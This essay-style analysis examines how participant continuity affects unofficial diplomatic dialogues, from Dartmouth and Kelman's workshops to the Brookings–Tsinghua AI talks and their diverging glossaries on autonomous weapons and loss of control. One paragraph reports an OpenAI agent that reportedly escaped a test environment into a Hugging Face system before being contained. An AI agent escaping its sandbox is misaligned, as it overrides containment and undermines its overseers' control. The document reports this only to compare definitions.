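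Voorhees's history of the Dartmouth Conference combines planning papers and reports with participants' memories. Its publisher concludes that the conference's impact "can never be measured precisely, but it was substantial". Voorhees was an associate of the Kettering Foundation, and Saunders and Zhurkin helped to draw the book's lessons, so even the fullest account comes from insiders. Saunders's *Dartmouth Conference Task Forces Documents, 1987*, a folder in an archive at George Mason University, contains a stenographic record of the regional task force's tenth session and lists of participants. With enough such records, a historian could calculate how often participants returned and see whether they became franker over time.

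### Kelman's continuing workshop

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran unofficial meetings between Israelis and Palestinians from 1971. Tibon (2017) counted more than 60 workshops and meetings over four decades. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, describes this type of meeting as small-group problem-solving led by an impartial third party of social scientists. The AI dialogues have no such third party, because institutes from the two sides usually run them together.

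Most groups in Kelman's early workshops met only once. In 1990 Kelman and Nadim Rouhana tried keeping the same people. They recruited six politically influential participants from each side for three meetings over a year, and the group kept meeting until August 1993, with some changes of membership. Kelman wanted people who were close to power but didn't hold it. In the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs' *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, he explained that a foreign ministry official "would be too constrained" because the other side might take any remark as policy.

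Official peace talks then opened in Madrid in 1991. According to Kelman, four of the six original Palestinians joined the negotiating teams, and several of the Israelis later took posts under Yitzhak Rabin, who became prime minister in 1992. This was close to the best possible result for anyone hoping to influence negotiations, but it was awkward for the workshop, because Kelman's objection to officials now applied to people he had recruited as private citizens. A low return rate can therefore be a sign of success, and an attendance list doesn't show whether members left because they lost interest or because they joined a cabinet.

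The Weatherhead Center, where Kelman worked, credits the workshops with helping to create the conditions for the Oslo agreement of 1993. That is plausible, but Kelman set out to recruit people who were already rising in politics. Their later careers show that he chose well, but are weaker evidence of what the meetings taught them.

### What ambassadors' departures cost

Better evidence on turnover comes from official diplomacy, where governments move people on a timetable. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, studied American ambassadors from 1960 to 2014. In a simple comparison, militarised disputes with the United States, meaning threats, displays or uses of force short of war, began in 1.9% of the country-years with an ambassadorial turnover and 1.0% of those without. This comparison could mislead in either direction, since Washington might withdraw an ambassador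 because it expects a dispute, or keep one in place for the same reason.

Malis avoided the problem by using the State Department's habit of rotating ambassadors after three years. If an ambassador arrived in a country three years ago, a turnover this year is about 25 percentage points more likely, and the arrival date should be unrelated to this year's disputes. Using only the turnover that this schedule predicts, Malis estimated that a change of ambassador raises the chance of a new dispute by 2.2 percentage points and cuts American exports to the country by about 10%. Malis found no such effects in the years just before and after the scheduled departure.

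The estimate for disputes is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost zero to more than four points. It also applies to countries where Washington keeps to the three-year schedule, and Malis found that career diplomats accounted for most of the effect. Still, the study is large and carefully designed, and it found harm even though the rest of the embassy staff stayed and the foreign country kept its embassy in Washington.

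Malis's work is weaker evidence about trust. Malis argues that a departing, acting or newly arrived envoy has less influence at home, so foreign governments have less reason to rely on the envoy's promises. Canada's salmon dispute with the United States illustrates this. In 1994 the US ambassador, James Blanchard, persuaded the White House to cap the American catch, and talks continued. Blanchard left in spring 1996, and the post stayed empty into the following year. In May 1997 the Canadian coast guard began seizing American boats. The Canadians had lost someone who could get things done in Washington, and this explanation doesn't depend on how much they had liked or trusted him.

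Participants in unofficial talks can't offer catch limits. Their departure also seldom leaves a vacancy, whereas the median gap between ambassadors was about 100 days. The figures of 2.2 points and 10% therefore can't be applied to a Track 2 dialogue, where the effect is likely to be much smaller. Two of Malis's observations do apply. A departing envoy finds it hard to get favours from colleagues, who know the envoy won't be able to return them, as in the final round of a repeated game. And a newcomer, however able, needs time to build goodwill. Both observations concern relations with colleagues at home, which suggests that the re-entry problem may deserve as much attention from organisers as friendship with the other side.

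Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, add that diplomats have more effect on policy when domestic politics occupies more of their leaders' attention. Diplomats matter less on issues that a president follows closely. If the same is true of unofficial contacts, continuity among them would matter most on the technical questions that leaders leave to others.

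### Cooperation without trust

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that trust has little to do with it, because rivals talk when they want something and stop when they no longer do. Dartmouth offers some support for this view. Its members had been together during the missile crisis, yet the series lapsed two years later because of the war in Vietnam.

The repeated-game argument for trust rests on self-interest. Neither player has to like the other or believe in the other's good character. Each keeps the other's confidences because the next meeting is worth more than anything gained by a leak, which is true only if both expect to be there. A purely self-interested group therefore has reason to care about who comes back, perhaps even more than a group of friends, who might keep a confidence after they had stopped meeting.

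Continuity makes little difference at the extremes. If neither side can gain by exploiting the other, strangers can cooperate as well as old acquaintances. If the temptation is big enough, nobody can be relied on. With R = 3, P = 1 and a weight of 0.9, cooperation fails once T exceeds 21, even if everyone returns every time. In an AI dialogue, published safety research is close to the first extreme, and the details of an unreleased military system are close to the second. Continuity can make a difference for topics in between, such as which risks worry officials at home or why a proposal failed, where participants may or may not be frank.

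People also do not always recognise their own interests. Saunders did not expect participants to give up what they fundamentally cared about, but found that they could discover interests they shared. The Tajik factions had wanted refugees to go home all along, but took nine days of meetings to agree that this was the subject to discuss. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review of the evidence for the United States Institute of Peace, lists the conditions under which contact between hostile groups works best. They cover both shared interests and personal acquaintance, and include a common task, mutual dependence, equal status and a real chance to get to know one another. The review concerns conflicts over identity and calls some of the evidence on dialogue dubious, so its list is more useful for deciding what to try than for predicting results.

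## Shared terms and unfinished work carried between rounds

Yevgeny Primakov's rule that each meeting should start where the last one left off works only if enough participants remember where that was. When members leave, the group loses their knowledge of what its terms meant, which questions it had settled, and why it settled them that way. Newcomers then reopen settled questions, often without realising it.

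A group can write down its definitions and list what it has agreed and dropped, but the reasons are harder to record. One participant may have accepted a vague phrase because a ministry at home would have objected to a precise one, and may have explained this to the other side in confidence. Putting the explanation in the minutes would break that confidence, so usually only the people who heard it know it. A few years later a successor finds the vague phrase, takes it for careless drafting and proposes a more precise one.

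### From private memos to two glossaries

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began without a common vocabulary and later published its attempts to build one. Participants differ on when it started. Chris Meserole told the Brookings webinar that it was "in 2018 or so". Xiao Qian said that in July 2019, after a session on AI governance at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, Brookings first asked Fu Ying about holding talks between the two countries. The first round followed that October.

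Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how it understood particular topics. Meserole thought the most valuable memos were about failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. If each country believes the other has not noticed these dangers, both have a reason to cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. The memos made it hard for anyone on either team to keep arguing that the other side did not understand the technology. A newcomer can also read a memo years later.

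Colin Kahl said that participants in the talks recognized early on that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other. They did not set up a terminology working group until the seventh round. CISS reported that the group first met by video on 10 August, apparently in 2023. According to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese experts proposed 64 terms, the Americans proposed 42, and the two sides arrived at a "joint interpretation" of 25.

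The two teams discussed the first six terms at the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024. Each team presented the definitions that its own government's agencies had published, and they compared the two sets. Brookings later explained that they were not looking for a single definition that both sides could barely accept. In August 2024 the teams therefore published two glossaries with the same 26 headings but separate entries, although China Daily described the result as a shared glossary.

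The next batch of terms was about risk. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, Xiao and Tucker Hamilton, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force, chaired a session on more than 20 of them, according to CISS's summary of the round (2025). The American team published nine new entries a month later. "Loss of control" took longer, and participants worked on it at the 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's report on that round (2025). Both teams published entries in January 2026, but CISS (2026) still listed the term among the main subjects of the 14th round, in Munich that February.

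Kahl credited this work to "consistent teams" of experts. The organisers have not published attendance lists for each round, but two Chinese lists from 2024 allow a partial check. CISS named 17 members of its project team in April and 14 members of its glossary group in August, and 11 people are on both lists. Two of the three newcomers work at the National University of Defense Technology. They may have been on the team all along, since CISS said in April that some members "prefer not to be identified". The overlap is good evidence of a stable Chinese core over a few months, but only the organisers' statements support the claim of consistency over seven years and on the American side.

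### Where the definitions differ

The glossaries are most useful where they disagree. The table below paraphrases three pairs of entries. The American entries are from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the team has updated twice. The first two Chinese entries are from CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), and the third is from CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

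| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is able to override it | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning; "acceptable" if humans keep control and can intervene |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough to ensure that an attack is lawful; they have proper training and a tested weapon | Humans confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target and before the strike |
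| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee the system | The system does not operate according to the objectives people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

A drone that picks its own targets but that an operator can recall is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, from a Pentagon directive. Under the Chinese definition, from a 2022 government paper, it is not an "unacceptable" one, because someone can stop it. If the two governments agreed to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons, the Americans might suppose that the ban covered the drone, and the Chinese would not. Under the Chinese definition, the ban might cover few other weapons either, since few armed forces want a weapon they can't switch off.

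The teams had announced in April 2024 that they agreed AI-enabled weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". That phrase was broad enough to allow the differing descriptions in the second pair of entries. An officer who presses "confirm" three times without understanding the situation could meet the Chinese description but would fail the American one. The reverse might be true of an officer who makes one well-informed decision to launch a well-tested weapon.

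The Chinese team also noted that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term. It isn't an official US term either; the Pentagon uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". The American entry draws on a paper by two scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, and does not represent US policy.

The difference over "loss of control" could matter soonest. The Chinese entry also covers terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Many Americans would call that misuse, because the AI system may be doing exactly what its user asks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line on AI risk in September 2026. If the two governments agreed to use the line for losses of control, Washington might not think to call about a terrorist using a chatbot in this way, even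 though Beijing might expect it to.

Newcomers can misunderstand even familiar English terms. The American team uses "existential risk" to mean the danger of an event that would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of humanity, or put at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment out of use, even temporarily. Many AI safety researchers use the term for human extinction or something close to it. A scientist who joined the dialogue from that field could discuss existential risk at length before anyone noticed that the others meant something different.

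### What the entries leave out

Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the dialogue through the terminology group in 2023, told the webinar that the point was to understand why the two sides define things differently. The glossaries contain little explanation of these differences. A reader can see that two entries differ, but not whether the teams argued about the difference, decided to leave it alone or never noticed it. The glossaries also don't explain why the teams dropped so many of the terms they proposed.

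An entry's content depends partly on who wrote it. Li Qiang, who wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control, is a professor of military law and was on both 2024 lists. Li suggests adapting two tests from international law, "overall control" and "effective control", which lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. An engineer would probably not have turned to international law. If Li left, a successor would have the written entry but might not know how the Americans had reacted to the tests or which objections Li had already answered.

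The arms control committee of the US National Academies and its counterpart, the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, had been meeting for about 20 years when they published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security in 2008. It has roughly 1,000 terms, and an interpreter or a new delegate can use it without having attended any of the meetings. The AI teams published their first 26 headings after less than five years of meetings.

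The two projects dealt with somewhat different problems, however. A bilingual glossary gives the Chinese equivalent of an English term. People can agree on the translation and still disagree about which weapons the term covers, and the AI teams tried to bring out this second kind of disagreement. The nuclear committees could also draw on decades of treaties and official documents in which many of their terms already had a settled use. The AI teams sometimes could not find an equivalent at all. In American military usage, a "decision point" is a point in time and space where a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team could offer only the general idea of a commander's decision-making.

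Another nuclear example encouraged the AI teams more directly. Xiao said the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions, which suggested that persistence could bring agreement on sensitive terms.

### Judging a group after one or two rounds

In July 2026, after seven years of the dialogue, Ryan Hass of Brookings said on the institution's podcast that its progress had been "very jagged". Some meetings felt as if nothing was happening, and then the dialogue would suddenly become more productive. If such groups work this way, one or two rounds are poor evidence of whether a group is any good.

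Suppose that a promising group has a one-in-four chance of a visible advance in each round, and a hopeless group has no chance. The promising group will have nothing to show after two rounds 56% of the time (0.75²), so a funder who closes every group without an advance by then will close more than half of the promising ones. If the two kinds of group are equally common, two rounds without an advance reduce the probability that a group is promising only from 50% to 36%. After eight such rounds the probability is 9%, and giving up looks much more reasonable. The one-in-four figure is only an illustration, but any modest chance of success leads to the same conclusion.

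The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue would have done badly in an early review, because after two rounds it had only produced memos and helped its members get to know each other. The terminology group came at the seventh round, and the glossaries came only after the ninth. Replacing most of the members in between would have meant explaining the memos, and the disagreements that came out of them, to newcomers.

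Hass's remark is also convenient for anyone running a dialogue, because an organiser can always say that the breakthrough will come next time. The jumps also need not come from accumulated work. Xiao said that new sanctions made the talks harder, so a productive round may have coincided with a better political mood. Groups that never had a breakthrough have mostly closed, so their members are not on podcasts describing long periods without progress.

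Organisers can partly judge whether a quiet round made progress by checking whether its working papers advanced. In February 2024 the teams had no published glossary, but they had already collected more than 100 proposals and interpreted 25 terms together. If such a list has not advanced for three or four rounds, uneven progress becomes a less convincing explanation.

Official talks can fail for lack of the same groundwork. Hass called the Biden administration's one AI dialogue with China, held in Geneva in 2024, "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the result. As a leader of the unofficial series, Hass has an interest in the comparison, but his explanation fits the advice from Xiao, on the Chinese side, that the teams had to align their objectives.

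### Questions that the shared language has no words for

Kwa Chong Guan, a Singaporean member of CSCAP, the Asia-Pacific security council, thought a common language could become a limitation. In *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Ball and Kwa, 2010), he accepted that CSCAP had become an epistemic community, a network of experts who share concepts, standards of evidence and policy aims, and that its common way of talking about security had helped to produce trust. But he thought this common language had also kept members working on problems whose causes and effects they already understood, and had not prepared them for the political upheavals that followed the 1997 Asian financial crisis.

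Kwa's main example was a CSCAP study group on energy security that met from 2006 to 2008. Some members assumed that states would compete to secure oil and gas, while others assumed that markets and cooperation would maintain supplies. They never stated these assumptions. The group recommended more renewable energy, including biofuels and hydroelectric power, but did not discuss how much risk from new energy technologies would be acceptable or who should decide. Kwa compared this with nuclear power, which was a matter for engineers and regulators in the 1950s but became a public controversy from the 1970s. The security experts had many terms for threats to supply, but their discussions left out the people who would live near energy projects such as dams.

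Kwa proposed turning CSCAP into a "learning" community that would include advocacy groups and other non-governmental organisations as well as the usual experts. Its members would spend less time telling policymakers what good practice was and more time finding out how different people, including policymakers, understood a problem.

The example supports including different kinds of people more than it supports a case against continuity. In 2004, CSCAP had replaced its long-running working groups with short-lived study groups, partly to keep up with events. The energy group was one of these study groups, and it still missed the question. Kwa also gave a simpler reason for the omission, that members wanted straightforward recommendations. A complete change of membership would not have helped if the new members had also been security specialists who wanted to finish a memorandum quickly.

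Kwa's warning seems to apply more strongly to AI, because the technology can change a lot between rounds. Both August 2024 glossaries define artificial intelligence using documents from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. After its January 2026 update, the American glossary had 36 headings, but none for large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence. Its entry on loss of control mentions "misalignment", which also has no entry. The teams chose to draw on official publications, which makes the definitions more useful to governments but also means waiting for governments to publish something.

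Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test into an environment belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and that people contained with the help of a Chinese model. Under the Chinese entry, this was probably a loss of control, since the agent was presumably not meant to leave. Under the American entry, it depends on whether humans were ever "unable to direct or oversee" the agent. Neither entry specifies how long a loss of control must last, or whether an escape still counts once someone has contained it. The entries were less than nine months old when Xiao's article appeared.

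The choice of words is also political. Dong argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么* ("What is AI's greatest risk?") that naming the risks of AI has itself become a contest. American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" puts American companies at the centre, as both the source of the danger and the partners needed to control it. Europeans prefer "ethics" and "trustworthy AI", which suit their experience as regulators. A group that settles on one of these vocabularies for convenience may also adopt its view of the problem. Separate entries under common headings give some protection, although somebody still has to choose the headings.

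In the January 2025 webinar, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams discussed artificial general intelligence even though their glossary had no agreed definition of it. Hass observed that the Chinese participants tended to be more sceptical that it would arrive soon. Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead there, and Xiao replied that Chinese experts were fiercely divided. The teams were still able to find out that they disagreed, and that the disagreement did not split neatly by country.

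The dialogues also use invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, said even simple hypothetical cases got participants away from their scripts. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and at some in-person rounds Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most. Participants can also use a scenario to discuss a problem before anyone has a term for it. In Dubai, for example, the teams worked through a case of AI systems behaving inconsistently, a problem that still has no heading in the American glossary.

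## How regular participants reach their governments, and how they lose that reach

A shared definition or a lesson from a simulated crisis helps a government only if someone passes it on to officials there. This takes four steps. A participant must learn something that officials at home don't already know, and understand it correctly. The participant must then tell someone, who must hold a post where the information is useful and must believe it. If each step has an independent 70% chance of success, information gets through about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). If the chance that the listener still holds the right post falls to 10% and the other chances stay the same, the figure drops to 3%.

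Long service usually helps with the first step, but people who know each other can still misunderstand each other. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists suggested that sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", could help police a ban on underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December and offered two or three inspections a year. He believed the Americans had indicated they would accept that number. A Soviet diplomat had discussed inspections with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, and the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov had discussed them with Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser and a veteran of Pugwash. Neither American thought he had offered to accept two or three, and Washington wanted at least seven.

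Khrushchev later complained to Norman Cousins, the founder of the Dartmouth Conference, that he had talked his government into accepting three inspections and had then been made to look foolish. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. The scientists' proposal had reached both leaders within three months, but so had a misunderstanding about the number of inspections, which damaged Khrushchev's standing with his colleagues.

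### Missile defence and the Disarmament Study Group

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives the fullest account of how such contacts affected Soviet policy, with missile defence as one of its main cases. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The Soviet participants found this hard to accept because defending their own cities seemed plainly right to them, and their government was already building a system around Moscow.

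The Americans could repeat the argument in a smaller group, the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, an offshoot of Pugwash in which many of the same people met from 1964 into the 1970s. Paul Doty, who later led Dartmouth's arms control task force, organised the American side. Ruina and Wiesner returned, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, also took part. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet side, which included the physicist Lev Artsimovich.

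At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the American argument. He told President Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. The study group discussed the subject again in Moscow that December. In June 1968 the Soviet government said it was ready to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted each country to two defended sites.

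Millionshchikov's rank in the Academy gave him access to senior officials in Moscow. The Americans' access improved in January 1969, when Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser and began consulting Doty and several colleagues informally. Nixon still went ahead with Safeguard, a missile defence system that many of these scientists opposed.

Evangelista argues that the repeated discussions helped Soviet scientists make the case against missile defence at home. There are several other explanations for the change in the Soviet position. The Moscow system was expensive and worked poorly. In September 1967 the United States announced a system of its own, so a treaty would now restrict the Americans too. McNamara had also made the scientists' argument through official channels. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a Soviet bomb designer whose secret work kept him away from such meetings,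 wrote to the party leadership arguing that both sides should give up missile defences. A Soviet insider could evidently reach that conclusion without attending the dialogue. The timing of the change, between mid-1967 and mid-1968, fits all of these explanations.

Later archival work has put more weight on the role of governments. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), edited by Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, describes early Pugwash scientists who had to balance their independence against ties to states that watched them and tried to use them. Soviet participants needed permission to travel and reported to the authorities when they returned. The reporting made transfer easier in one way, because officials always heard about the meeting. But the need for permission makes it harder to credit long service for good access. A Soviet scientist who came to many rounds had kept official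 approval throughout, so good access may have caused regular attendance as much as it resulted from it.

The study group also lost Artsimovich, who died in March 1973, and Millionshchikov, who died that May. The group ended a few years later.

### Seismographs in Kazakhstan

In the 1980s Evgeny Velikhov, another vice-president of the Soviet Academy, was the participant best placed to reach his government, because he was already advising Mikhail Gorbachev. From 1983 he met repeatedly with Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, and other members of the Federation of American Scientists.

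Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The Reagan administration refused to do the same, arguing in part that it could not verify a ban. That autumn von Hippel suggested to Velikhov that private American seismologists might monitor the Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy. By July its team had instruments running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the site. According to Evangelista, Velikhov pushed the project through despite opposition from the Soviet military.

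The Americans had many more people to persuade. The project gave congressional supporters of a test ban an answer to the objection about verification. In August 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to stop nearly all American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained. Congressional leaders dropped the measure before that October's Reykjavik summit, and American testing continued. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

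The lasting result was in verification. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in an official joint experiment, and in 1990 they agreed on monitoring rules for two older treaties that limited the size of explosions. In *Catalysts of Change*, Kai-Henrik Barth (2006) credits the scientists with helping to bring this about.

The scientists cannot have caused Gorbachev's moratorium, which he announced before anyone proposed the stations. He had other reasons to open military sites to foreigners. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 had shown how damaging secrecy could be, and that September the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises under a European agreement unrelated to the seismologists. Von Hippel and Velikhov probably greatly influenced how and when foreign instruments first reached the Soviet test area, but had much less influence on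 Gorbachev's wish to stop testing.

Evangelista explains the difference between the two capitals by the structure of their governments. Outsiders have trouble reaching the leader of a centralised state, but a leader they persuade can act. In an open political system, outsiders can get meetings easily but struggle to get a policy adopted, because many other people can block it. A Soviet participant with one powerful patron could therefore achieve a good deal, while the Americans needed contacts throughout Congress and the executive branch and could still fail.

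A participant who relies on a single patron can lose access when that patron leaves office. Velikhov lost his special access when Gorbachev left office in December 1991. By then Roald Sagdeev, another Soviet physicist prominent in these contacts, had married President Eisenhower's granddaughter and moved to Maryland.

### What the Israeli–Palestinian organisers relied on

Famous Cold War cases are a biased sample, because dialogues that never reached officials are less likely to be written about. In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) tried to cover a whole field. They listed 79 unofficial projects between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004, asked pioneers in the region to check the list, and classified each project by period, purpose and type of participant. They then interviewed 19 organisers and held two workshops with ten more organisers at each, one in Istanbul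 for those who worked at the grassroots and one in Washington for those who worked with elites.

| Participants | Projects to improve relationships | Projects to produce proposals or other results |
|---|---|---|
| Grassroots | 27 | 1 |
| Elites and professionals | 13 | 38 |

The elite projects depended heavily on whether official negotiations were under way. Çuhadar and Dayton counted 32 of them between the Oslo agreement of 1993 and the collapse of the talks in 2000, but only ten in the period of violence that followed. Grassroots projects rose from 11 to 14. The later period was shorter, about four years against seven, so the raw numbers exaggerate the fall in elite projects. Per year, elite projects dropped by a little under half and grassroots projects roughly doubled. Many organisers stopped bringing influential people together when there were no negotiations for them to influence.

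Most organisers of elite projects hoped to reach decision-makers by choosing the right participants, usually a mixture of politically influential people and experts. They chose carefully but had only vague ideas of what participants would do when they got home, and most showed little interest in how officials made decisions. They also disagreed about who the right people were, and nobody had tested their opinions. One recommended only senior figures, another wanted technical experts with political connections, and a third thought journalists were the most effective.

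In the projects with the most direct effect on negotiations, members also contacted official mediators and negotiators, or joined the negotiating teams. One Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue about the future of Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit in 2000, and the mediators tried out some of its ideas in the talks. Çuhadar's earlier research, which the article summarises, found that even this direct access worked only if the official team was open to outside information, however influential the participants were.

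Nearly half of the organisers raised what they called the "usual suspects" problem: the same people kept taking part, and most of them already favoured peace. Several organisers wanted to bring in more extreme political figures or newly rising ones. The inventory recorded types of participants, not individuals, so it cannot show how often the same people returned. The organisers' complaint is still some evidence of the problem, because they had every reason to defend their own invitation lists. The problem also weakens the last step of transfer, because an official who doubts the value of talking to the other side will not learn much from hearing that a lifelong supporter of talks found the latest meeting useful.

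The organisers seldom shared results with one another, and some said competition for donors discouraged it. The overlap in participants across AI dialogues probably lets regulars carry information between series. But if those series all rely on the same few people to brief the government, they can all lose access at once.

### Why contacts disappear at different speeds

Suppose a participant starts with ten useful contacts in government and makes no new ones. If one in ten of the remaining contacts leaves government each year, about five are left after seven years. If each change of governing party also removes seven in ten of those who remain, two changes in those seven years would probably leave none, since the expected number is 0.4.

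The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have lasted seven years and spanned two changes of government in Washington, in January 2021 and January 2025. The example's numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difference. To keep ten contacts, a participant in the more stable system needs about one new contact a year, while the American needs about seven at once, just after a change of government, when the new officials are busiest and know the participant least.

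Some American participants lose their reach in Washington only temporarily, because officials who leave with their party often spend a few years at think tanks or universities and return when it wins again. Meanwhile, the former officials with time for unofficial dialogues tend to come from the party that is out of power. Colin Kahl, who has led the American delegation, served in President Biden's Pentagon. Ryan Hass handled Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit for President Obama. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, was at the Council on Foreign Relations by the time he published advice on the 2026 talks. McGuire discloses in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that he also worked on arms control at the State Department during the first Trump administration. People with careers like his, and retired military officers, may keep more contacts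 through a change of party than political appointees do.

John Allen, who led the American side in the early rounds, resigned as president of Brookings in June 2022 during a federal investigation into whether he had lobbied for Qatar. He denied wrongdoing, and the Justice Department later closed the case without charges. CISS reported that Fu Ying and Cecilia Rouse, a later president of Brookings, spoke at the 12th round in February 2025.

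The institute kept the dialogue going, and the change of leader may have improved its access for a while. Allen had left government in 2015, whereas Kahl left the Pentagon in 2023 and took over the delegation soon afterwards, while many of his former colleagues were still in their jobs. That advantage lasted less than two years, until January 2025. When an organiser recruits a recent official, the access that person brings may end on a date known in advance.

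Chinese participants have had the same president and the same governing party throughout. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, could keep working through her existing relationships, while her American counterparts had to rebuild theirs. But access in China can also end suddenly. Officials retire, and the leadership removed Foreign Minister Qin Gang in July 2023 after only seven months. When an official is removed, people who depended on that official may lose other contacts too, because colleagues may not want to be associated with the person removed. Evangelista's account of Soviet scientists suggests the same trade-off, in which relationships in a one-party state usually last longer but a participant may depend on fewer of them.

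The unequal speeds can also cause trouble inside the dialogue. A Chinese participant may assume that an American has the same influence as three years ago, and send a message through someone the White House no longer listens to. Participants could check by asking their counterparts at each round whom they have briefed since the last one, although the answers might not be candid.

### The re-entry problem

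Contacts who keep their posts may still stop believing what a participant tells them. The re-entry problem is the difficulty of persuading people at home who did not take part in the dialogue. A participant who has spent 11 rounds with the other side's experts may have good reasons to think that a certain colonel is sincere. An official who has never met the colonel hears only the conclusion, and may suspect that years of socializing with the colonel have swayed the participant's judgment.

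Rules against attribution make this worse, because participants often can't share the evidence that would persuade someone who wasn't in the room, such as who told them something or how they know it is true.

A participant who grows close to the other side can lose influence with their own government. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side is serious about a proposal, and a participant reports that it is. If the official thinks the participant would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the report raises the chance to 56%. If the official thinks the participant has grown so fond of the other side that they would say so 80% of the time even when it wasn't true, the same report raises the chance to only about 33%. The participant may be honest and may even be right, but the report's influence depends on how much the official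 trusts their judgement. Officials will trust it more if the participant sometimes brings back bad news.

Pugwash faced this problem early. Its first host and benefactor, Cyrus Eaton, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet Union in 1960, and American scientists in the movement tried to distance themselves somewhat from him. The following year, a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a hostile staff study of the conferences. Such critics could discredit the scientists by suggesting that the Soviet side was using them, without showing that any of their proposals were technically wrong.

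Herbert Kelman concluded that a group of this kind should remain an uneasy coalition, because members who grow too close to each other lose credibility in their own communities. This is awkward for organisers, who need members to trust each other enough to speak frankly. But two members can be friends, keep each other's confidences and still oppose each other's governments in public. They will probably keep more credibility at home than two members who have begun to sign the same articles.

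American participants in the AI talks seem aware of the danger. Hass said on the Brookings podcast that he had met scepticism about unofficial dialogues both inside government and after leaving it. R. David Edelman said their dialogue took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and that participants have to represent the realities of the relationship fully. A sceptical official could accept that description. Edelman claimed only that participants might contribute better ideas than officials would otherwise have, not that they had better access than diplomats.

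Suspicion can also keep people from attending. In May 2026, Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* quoted a complaint that senior Western figures had become harder to bring into direct contact with China on AI, although a friendly summit might help. Chinese participants face a different suspicion. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that month that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment systems that the United States alone had defined. A Chinese regular who came home recommending an American testing method, however good, would have to answer that objection before anyone discussed the method.

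### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest claim that unofficial AI dialogues have changed policy is about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, at their last meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Brookings also lists agreements on human control over nuclear decisions among the achievements of its dialogue with Tsinghua.

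*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on Chinese AI safety policy, attributes the statement to the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. The two accounts are compatible, since the unofficial participants may have prepared ideas that the diplomats then used. The "only" in Shanahan's remark is harder to support. The United States had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Washington needed no persuading. The open question is why Beijing agreed, and neither account cites Chinese documents or the testimony of a Chinese official on that point.

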